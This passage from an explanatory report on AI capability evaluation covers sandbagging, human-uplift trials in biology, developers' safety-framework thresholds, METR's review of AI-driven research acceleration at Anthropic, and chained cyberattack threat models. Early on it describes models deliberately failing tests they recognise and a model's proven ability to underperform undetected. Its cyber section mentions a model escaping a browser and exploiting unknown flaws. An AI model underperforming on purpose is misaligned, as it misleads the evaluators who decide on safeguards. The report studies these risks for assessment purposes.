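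Capability scores are also unreliable if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that can solve 80% of a set of tasks, but recognises half of them as tests and deliberately fails those, would score 40%. Giving the model better tools would not necessarily help, because it could still withhold effort. It might do so mainly on the dangerous tasks that assessors care about most.

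OpenAI's finding that Astra could underperform undetected makes this a practical concern. The tests showed only that Astra can do this, so they do not show that its ordinary scores are too low. However, if the systems that monitor its reasoning flag nothing, that is weak evidence of full effort. This doubt does not apply to high scores, because a model cannot reach 100% on ExploitBench by holding back.

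### Untested skills and unreleased models

If nobody tests a skill, assessors have no score to correct. Until recently, there had been little testing of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies of physical laboratory work were rare, and were either short or had at most ten participants. Most evidence came from written questions and planning exercises. Incidents sometimes reveal what tests have missed, as the Hugging Face attack did for OpenAI.

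Outsiders also can't test unreleased models, such as Anthropic's most capable internal model, unless the developer cooperates. Public measurements therefore describe the best released models, which may be well behind the best models in use.

### Research that tests older models

Published research trails even the released models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured by how much, in an audit that they posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303. A language model read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For each paper, the researchers then calculated

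gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with the necessary scores, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

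The size of the gap depends heavily on two assumptions. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text stated when testing took place, so the researchers generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Many papers named "ChatGPT" without a version, and in the main analysis the researchers treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023.

| Papers and assumptions | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
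| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Testing on the publication date | 14.84 |
| Testing a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" treated in the way least favourable to the hypothesis | 2.21 |

The main analysis assumes which model "ChatGPT" refers to, and this probably exaggerates the gap for some papers. In 189 cases, the full text named the actual model. The assumed model made the gap too large in 119 of these and correct in the other 70. Correcting those papers left the overall median unchanged, but most papers with this problem gave no way to check. The evidence is therefore good that research trails the frontier, but much weaker that it trails by ten points.

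Gringras and Salahshoor also repeated the analysis with the Artificial Analysis index and with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The units differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Index | Median gap | Change per year | Gap to a stronger model in the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 10.45 | +4.07 | 12.63 |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.43 | +28.84 | 111.89 |
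| Artificial Analysis | 5.0 | +6.92 | 0 |

The median gap and its growth were positive on all three indices, whichever test date the researchers assumed. The exception was the last column, which covers papers that tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as a paper that used a cheap version instead of the flagship. On the ECI, this gap had to be positive because the researchers included only papers where the alternative had a higher ECI. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median gap was zero, and the researchers did not determine why.

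Even on the ECI, the figure of 12.63 depends on a single release date. Of the 4,014 papers, 2,588 involved the same pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The rules required the two releases to be within 90 days of each other, and the dates in the data were exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, and using that date would exclude the pair and reduce the median to 8.54.

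The audit did not test whether newer models would have changed any paper's conclusions. A model with a higher ECI may still fail at a particular medical or legal task. But an assessor who reads that "AI" can't do something needs to know which model the researchers tested and how. Only 21.2% of the full texts of papers on models that can reason disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

### When tests overstate the danger

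High benchmark scores can also overstate how much a model helps a person. Hong and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants were less likely to have answers blocked than users of an ordinary product.

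Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). A companion survey of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video demonstrates manual technique better than text.

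These results do not show that AI made no difference. The two groups were only one success apart, and so few people completed the tasks that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

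The researchers also warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI. More skilful users might have got better help, and newer models might do better. But the trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks, so success would not have shown that someone could carry out the whole process alone.

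Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. The study had only 57 participants, who knew which condition they were in. Many of the AI models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so better models are unlikely to account for most of the difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. An assessor who relied on the computer-based result would probably overestimate how much these models helped with laboratory work.

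### Measuring human uplift directly

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should routinely measure how much a model adds to people's ability to cause harm. They recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, using harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Their main measure is

uplift ratio = performance with AI / performance without AI

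For the core sequence in the laboratory trial, the ratio is 5.2 / 6.6, or 0.79. Vaccaro and colleagues value the ratio for comparing different tasks because it has no unit, but it only partly makes tasks comparable. If people without AI already get 50% of the answers right, the ratio can't exceed 2, however good the AI is. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% also gives the same ratio as one from 10% to 50%, although the second adds a hundred times as many successes. An assessor judging marginal risk therefore needs both rates as well as the ratio.

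If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite, which the researchers treat as a sign that AI has made a new kind of harm possible. But a small study could easily produce an infinite ratio by chance. If each person had a 6.6% chance of success without AI, a group of ten would have no successes about half the time.

Larger studies reduce this problem but are expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase. With a baseline of 6.6%, detecting a fivefold increase would take about 60 people in each group, so the laboratory trial was large enough. Detecting a twofold increase would take more than 500 in each group.

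Another objection is that trials are slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. This approach would need many more trials than exist, and the contrast between the two biology studies suggests that laboratory work and computer work would need separate predictions.

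Measuring human uplift also misses what a model can do alone. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were failing to elicit some of the models' capability. Testing the model alone would reveal that capability. For a danger such as hacking, where an AI agent may carry out the attack itself, that result could matter more than the uplift.

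### Which gaps a shared measure would expose

If every developer used the same test, harness, computing budget and rules for refusals and cheating, assessors could no longer mistake a difference in those choices for a difference in capability. The treatment of cheating, for example, substantially changed Sol's time horizon. Requiring developers to report the model version and test date would also make outdated evidence easy to spot. Vaccaro and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to track how much their models help people cause harm, but use different tasks and criteria. A shared protocol would at least make their results comparable.

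Other gaps would become harder to see. If the shared test omitted hands-on virology, the omission would affect every model's score, and no competing test would show a different result. If the best models all scored near the maximum, the test would also hide differences between them. A fixed test would give developers a single target to train for, and models might learn to recognise it. Better elicitation and outside testing could reduce some of these problems, but no one could detect them from a standard score alone.

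Comparing measures with different weaknesses can help reveal the gaps in each. For instance, refusals and a poor harness don't affect pretraining loss, but pretraining loss misses the effects of later training. OpenAI investigated Sol's settings because its low score on ARC-AGI-3 did not fit with its success in mathematics. If developers had used only ARC-AGI-3, they would have had much less reason to doubt the score.

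## Why safety frameworks reach different verdicts

Two developers can agree on a model's test results and still disagree about whether it needs stronger safeguards, because their safety frameworks may set different thresholds or require different degrees of certainty that a model has crossed them. Published verdicts also usually concern different models, which the companies tested at different times and judged on different evidence. An assessor comparing two verdicts therefore has to check each of these differences as a possible explanation.

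### How five developers define their thresholds

The table paraphrases five developers' thresholds for three dangers. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's from its framework of September 2025, and Microsoft's and Amazon's from their frameworks of February 2025. Anthropic's come from the 2026 versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. For AI research, the table follows the summary of the July version in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Developers revise these texts often, so the table may not match other versions.

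| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon. CB-2: does the same for expert teams and novel weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | No formal threshold in the February version | Progress in capabilities is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI |
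| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or makes a known one without human intervention | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates AI research, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
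| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| Microsoft | Significantly helps someone to develop and use a weapon | Significantly helps someone to carry out highly disruptive attacks | Completes expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research |
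| Amazon | Enables a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon | Enables a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of leading models |

Small differences in wording can change a verdict. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a known weapon from 5% to 15%. That is probably "meaningful" help under OpenAI's threshold, but the same model would fall short of Amazon's, because a novice who fails 85% of the time can't "reliably" produce the weapon. Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks refer to expected harm, which also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage each attack would do, and capability tests can't measure either.

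The AI research thresholds differ even in what they measure. Anthropic's measures the speed of progress, Amazon's whether a model can replace people, and OpenAI's High level how much a model helps them. OpenAI's Critical level can also be reached through speed, but only if OpenAI progresses five times as fast for several months. A company progressing three times as fast because of AI would be well over Anthropic's threshold and well under OpenAI's Critical threshold for speed.

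Microsoft uses general benchmarks as a first filter. It tests models on skills such as reasoning, mathematics, software engineering and tool use, then gives those that show leading ability deeper tests for specific dangers. This saves work on models that are unlikely to be dangerous. The filter is less reliable for specialised models than for general-purpose ones, because a model with unremarkable general scores but strong virology skills might never reach the virology test.

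The same five developers also decide differently who gives the verdict and how sure they have to be.

| Developer | Who decides | How sure the developer has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | For AI research, it must "observe or expect" the acceleration, in Cotra's summary, and AI must be a plausible cause |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | It has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out |
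| Google DeepMind | Internal governance councils | Early-warning tests raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Assessors assign a risk level from low to critical |
| Amazon | Senior leaders | Evaluations have to show that the model meets the threshold |

Under each of these frameworks, the company that wants to release the model makes the final decision. Outside testers may contribute evidence but cannot veto that decision.

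### How researchers have scored the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. It assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, it gives a score on every criterion, with the reasoning behind it and any supporting quotations.

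Their ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. A company might accept, for example, no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then work out which test results indicate a risk above that level and how effective its safeguards must be in response. If it couldn't make them that effective, it would pause development or deployment.

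No company came close to this ideal. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so two careful assessors could apply the same threshold to the same results and disagree. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

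| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last column combines the highest score any company received on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% on audits and 0% on risk tolerance, and another scored 0% on audits and 60% on risk tolerance, their averages would be 40% and 30%, but their combined best practice would be 70%. Across all 65 criteria, the combined score was 54%, three times the median, which the researchers take as evidence that companies could do much better now. The 54% figure probably overstates what is achievable, because the highest of 12 scores on a criterion will sometimes be one where the researchers were too generous.

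The study also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies received no credit for internal audit. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail.

These percentages describe written commitments, not behaviour. OpenAI acted more cautiously than a reader might have predicted from its score when it restricted its work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. The researchers acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved judgement. They derived their criteria from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and colleagues, so a low score partly means that a company organises its work differently from SaferAI's ideal. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in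 February 2026.

### How the standard of proof changes a verdict

A developer needs a rule for handling uncertain test results. For example, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling, the estimate would fall below the threshold, but the interval would extend above it.

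| Standard of proof | A model is over the threshold if | Verdict on the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Has shown | The whole interval is above 2 | Not over |
| More likely than not | The best estimate is above 2 | Not over |
| Cannot rule out | Any of the interval is above 2 | Over |

Two developers with the same data and the same threshold could thus require different safeguards, one because nobody had shown the models to be dangerous and the other because nobody had ruled it out.

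The standard of proof also affects a developer's incentive to test. Under a "has shown" standard, a developer that runs few tests is less likely to find that its model has crossed the threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, weak evidence counts against the model, so the developer has a reason to run better tests that might show it is below the threshold. The second standard will put expensive safeguards on some harmless models, but for dangers that could kill very large numbers of people, that is usually a less serious mistake than leaving a dangerous model without safeguards.

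### Biology: ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 5.5

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had similarly added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

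OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both roughly mean that a system can help people with limited training make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 is closer to OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a 2025 system, High but not Critical, and Anthropic similarly placed a much newer system above CB-1 but below CB-2. A reader who saw only the labels might miss this similarity and think that OpenAI considered its system highly dangerous while Anthropic considered its own only moderately so.

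The assessments differ in the systems they cover, their dates and their standards of proof. The two models are more than a year apart, and OpenAI reached its verdict as a precaution. The laboratory trial ran in the same summer that OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, and its comparison group had only the internet, which is fairly close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. But the trial's uncertainty interval was too wide to settle whether the precaution was necessary.

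The higher thresholds could produce conflicting verdicts. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could make a known virus without human help, it would be Critical under OpenAI's framework, but it would not necessarily reach CB-2, because the virus would not be novel. A shared virology benchmark would show which company's model had the stronger skills, but not whether automation or novelty was the better criterion for the threshold.

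### Cyberattack: how other frameworks would class Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical level. None of the other four companies has published a verdict on it, but their thresholds suggest how they might class a model of their own with the same abilities.

Such a model would probably exceed the threshold in Amazon's framework, which concerns finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation. In OpenAI's tests, Astra used two previously unknown flaws. However, experts led the assessments in which Astra broke out of a browser and took control of an operating system, so Amazon would need to establish that a moderately skilled attacker could get similar results.

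Google DeepMind would probably also class the model as over its threshold, if it judged that the additional attacks would cause severe harm. The company's 2025 framework has only one level for cyberattacks, so a model somewhat weaker than Astra could receive the same verdict. Microsoft would probably rate the model high or critical, on a scale it uses for all the dangers it tracks. The model would not have crossed any formal threshold at Anthropic, because the company's February policy had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic might still have restricted the model's release, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of that model's hacking skills.

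Safety frameworks disagree mainly because their thresholds differ. If Anthropic and OpenAI had identical models, OpenAI could announce its first Critical system while Anthropic announced no change of level, even if both restricted access in the same way. An outsider who compared only the labels would learn little about the models.

The standard of proof also affects the verdict, even within OpenAI's framework. Since the expert exercises covered only one browser and one operating system, an assessor who required proof for "many" systems could have left Astra at High. With a shared cyber test, both assessors could compare Astra with other models, but they would still have to agree on how many systems it must defeat.

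Dates will matter more over time because defenders can improve their systems. If software companies use AI to find and fix flaws, a model that can break into many well-protected systems today may fail against the same systems next year. The threshold would then be harder to reach even though the model's skills hadn't changed.

### AI research: Anthropic's threshold and its own estimates

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the danger that AI systems will speed up their own development faster than people can make them safe. According to Cotra, a model or set of models meets the threshold only if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez writes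 in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

In May 2026, before the July policy, the outside reviewer METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its verdict on the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* nevertheless did not object to how Anthropic presented the available evidence.

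Between August and November, estimates by Anthropic and METR ranged from at least 1.5 times to about twice the earlier rate.

| Document | Estimate of the acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| The same report, private version | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times, with no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI |
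| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR's assessment, November | About 2 times |

The two versions of the August report show how rounding and wording can affect a verdict. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A framework with a fixed threshold attaches new obligations to the small step from 1.97 to 2.00, even though the danger doesn't change.

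### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, and records of who had contributed to progress. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

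On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that most of the staff on the project believed Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. That range is their judgement, not a statistical confidence interval.

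Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a narrower statistical estimate. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

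The estimate also depended on which models METR included. With models from all developers, it fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR said this was why its figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card.

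METR's data included three internal models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi notes that an outsider looking only at the released models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. With the internal models included, a lasting acceleration looked more plausible.

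METR compared progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the average had been 14 index points a year and the fastest sustained rate 17 (the second figure is invented), progress at 26.6 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. METR's reasons why its estimate might be too high include the possibility that Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow and the estimate's reliance on tasks that are easy to check.

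The estimate might also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

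### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing more of the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. People could have invented the training methods behind these models without help from AI. Anthropic's framework therefore needs a separate estimate of how much AI contributed to the acceleration.

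METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It judged that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% estimate is subjective and has substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

One simple way to combine the two estimates is

acceleration due to AI = 1 + s(r − 1)

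Here r is the rate of progress compared with the old rate, and s is AI's share of the increase. A rate of 1.9 and a share of 80% give 1.72.

| Rate of progress | If AI's share is 50% | If it is 80% | If it is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2.25 times | 1.63 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

If the threshold requires AI alone to have doubled the rate of progress, the overall rate would have to be 2.25 times as fast when AI's share of the acceleration is 80%. If it requires only a doubling with AI as a plausible main cause, a rate of 2 is enough. Cotra's summary supports the more inclusive reading. The September finding concerned "a twofold acceleration attributable to AI", which is closer to the stricter one. That finding also required the acceleration to be sustained. AI's contribution grew during the year, so the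 part due to AI had lasted less time than the acceleration as a whole.

Most of the evidence readers can see about AI's role is testimony. In interviews that Brinsa describes, one researcher told METR that experiments used to take a day or two each to set up, which discouraged people from running some of them, and that they now test many more ideas with AI's help. A colleague thought recruitment had probably contributed most to the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

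A twelvefold speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller overall speedup. Suppose AI makes half of a research project 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole project would take 54% of the original time, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

### The redactions and Anthropic's response

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. The public can examine the index estimate and its assumptions in some detail but has little means of checking the 80% figure.

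Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, responded on the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

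The argument about helping competitors is reasonable, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help others speed up theirs. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial reason to protect its methods. Anthropic could have let a regulator or a second evaluator see the full report without giving the details to competitors.

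### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious, stating in the document it filed for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

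These verdicts apply the same policy and capability threshold to the same company. They differ partly because METR's assessment came later and could include models that finished training after Anthropic's August report. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the standard of proof. METR's interval for the index, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of 2, so the index neither shows a doubling nor rules one out. The best estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, and METR's overall judgement is right at it.

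The words "expect" and "plausibly" suggest that Anthropic did not mean to wait for proof. If so, Cotra has the better argument about October, although METR's baseline differs from the policy's, which leaves real doubt. Anthropic's September finding is easier to defend if it refers to an acceleration that AI alone had caused and sustained. The policy would be easier to apply if Anthropic specified the baseline, the period over which it measures the new rate, and how much of the acceleration AI has to account for.

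### Which differences a common measure would remove

In the AI research case, METR and Anthropic described the results differently even though they used the same internal index and many of the same scores. A common measure would help with some sources of disagreement more than others.

| Source of disagreement | What a common measure would change |
|---|---|
| Systems | It would show whether one model is stronger than another, if the test covers the relevant skill |
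| Threshold | It would make thresholds comparable where developers can express them as scores, but would not make them equal |
| Evidence | It would remove differences in tests and harnesses, but not in access to unreleased models |
| Standard of proof | It would not choose between "has shown" and "cannot rule out" |
| Date | It would allow comparison across time if the scale stays stable and developers report when they tested |

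Common measures would help most in cybersecurity. If every developer ran the same hacking tests, outsiders could tell which models matched Astra, whether or not their developers called them "Critical". In biology, a common test would allow a direct comparison of ChatGPT agent with Claude Opus 5.5, but laboratory trials would still be needed to measure how much either helps a novice. In AI research, a common index could show whether other companies are accelerating as fast as Anthropic, but not why.

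Developers could remove more of the disagreement by publishing the verdict that each standard of proof would give. For METR's index estimate and a threshold of 2, they would report both "not shown" and "not ruled out", along with the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A regulator could then apply its own standard without guessing which one the developer had used.

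## Why a capability score does not give the size of a catastrophic risk

When assessors judge that a model has crossed a capability threshold, they are describing what it can do. The expected harm also depends on whether someone can combine the model's skills into a complete attack, how often people or the model itself would try, and what obstacles they would face. Assessors link capability to harm with a threat model, which describes who might cause a particular harm and the steps they would take.

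### Attacks as chains of steps

Suppose an attack on a company's network has four steps, and the attack fails if any step fails. The table gives invented success rates for two models.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Find a way into the network | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Take control of one computer | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Move from there to critical systems | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Disable them before anyone notices | 0.7 | 0.1 |
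| **Average** | **0.7** | **0.7** |
| **Whole attack, model alone** | **0.24** | **0.07** |
| **Whole attack, human expert does the last step** | **0.34** | **0.70** |

An index that averaged the four tests would give both models the same score. But the chance of completing the attack is the product of the four rates, so A is more than three times as likely to succeed as B. If the attacker is instead an expert who can reliably do the last step and needs help only with the first three, B is twice as dangerous as A. An assessor therefore has to decide which attacker to consider before judging which model is more dangerous.

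Improving the weakest step matters most. If B's success rate on the last step rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its chance of completing the attack alone doubles to 0.14. The same improvement on one of A's steps raises A's chance only from 0.24 to 0.27. In both cases the average rises by 0.025.

Steady progress can also look sudden when a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests this as an explanation for the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Earlier models could find individual flaws, but Mythos could combine five flaws that an attack needed all at once. Patel thinks the jump probably came more from the way cyberattacks combine flaws than from an unusual rise in intelligence. This is plausible because if a model's success rate on each of five steps rises from 50% to 90%, its success rate on the whole chain rises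 from 3% to 59%. But Patel calls his notes extremely rough and gives no success rates for the individual steps.

Multiplying the rates assumes that success at one step does not change the chance of success at another, but real steps often depend on each other. If poorly defended networks make every step easier, A might succeed at all four steps on the same 70% of networks, giving it a 0.7 chance of completing the attack. If it fails on different networks at each step, the chance could be close to zero. B's chance of completing the attack on its own can't exceed 0.1, however the steps are related, because it fails at the last step nine times in ten.

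Testers can avoid the assumption by running the whole attack. These tests take more work to build, and if a model fails at the first step, testers learn nothing about its skill at the fourth. Results for individual steps and for the whole attack are both useful because they can differ. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI got further at most steps but were no more likely to complete the core sequence.

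### Irregular's capability levels

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, proposes a way to use test results without merging the steps into one score. The method starts with a single skill. Testers write a set of tasks at each of several difficulty levels, run the model on every task several times, and calculate its success rate at each level. They then choose a threshold, such as 10%. The model's capability level for that skill is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that threshold.

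For example, a model might have these results on exploiting software flaws (the numbers are invented):

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 2% |

The model's capability level is slightly above 4 with a 10% rate, and would be slightly below 3 with a 50% rate. Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information, but argues that people often need a single number to make a decision.

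The assessor then compares the levels with a threat model. Attackers can usually carry out a threat in several ways, each requiring a different combination of skills. An AI model poses the risk if it meets all the minimum levels for at least one combination. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks without human help. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to this threat. The risk is much greater if the model also has a basic ability to exploit flaws and move between computers. An average score could rise as much from further progress in phishing as from gaining these missing skills.

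The choice of success rate needs care because the rates multiply. A model that just reaches 10% on each of four necessary skills would complete the attack about once in 10,000 runs. If it could make 20 independent attempts at each step, its chance of completing the attack would be about 60%. As with time horizons, the right rate depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

Irregular leaves the threat models to separate research and recommends tailoring them to each organisation's concerns. The results depend heavily on that work. If the assessor overlooked an expert who could supply a missing skill, model B would seem not to meet the requirements, even though the expert could use it to complete the attack.

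### What lies outside capability

For deliberate misuse, a simple estimate of risk is

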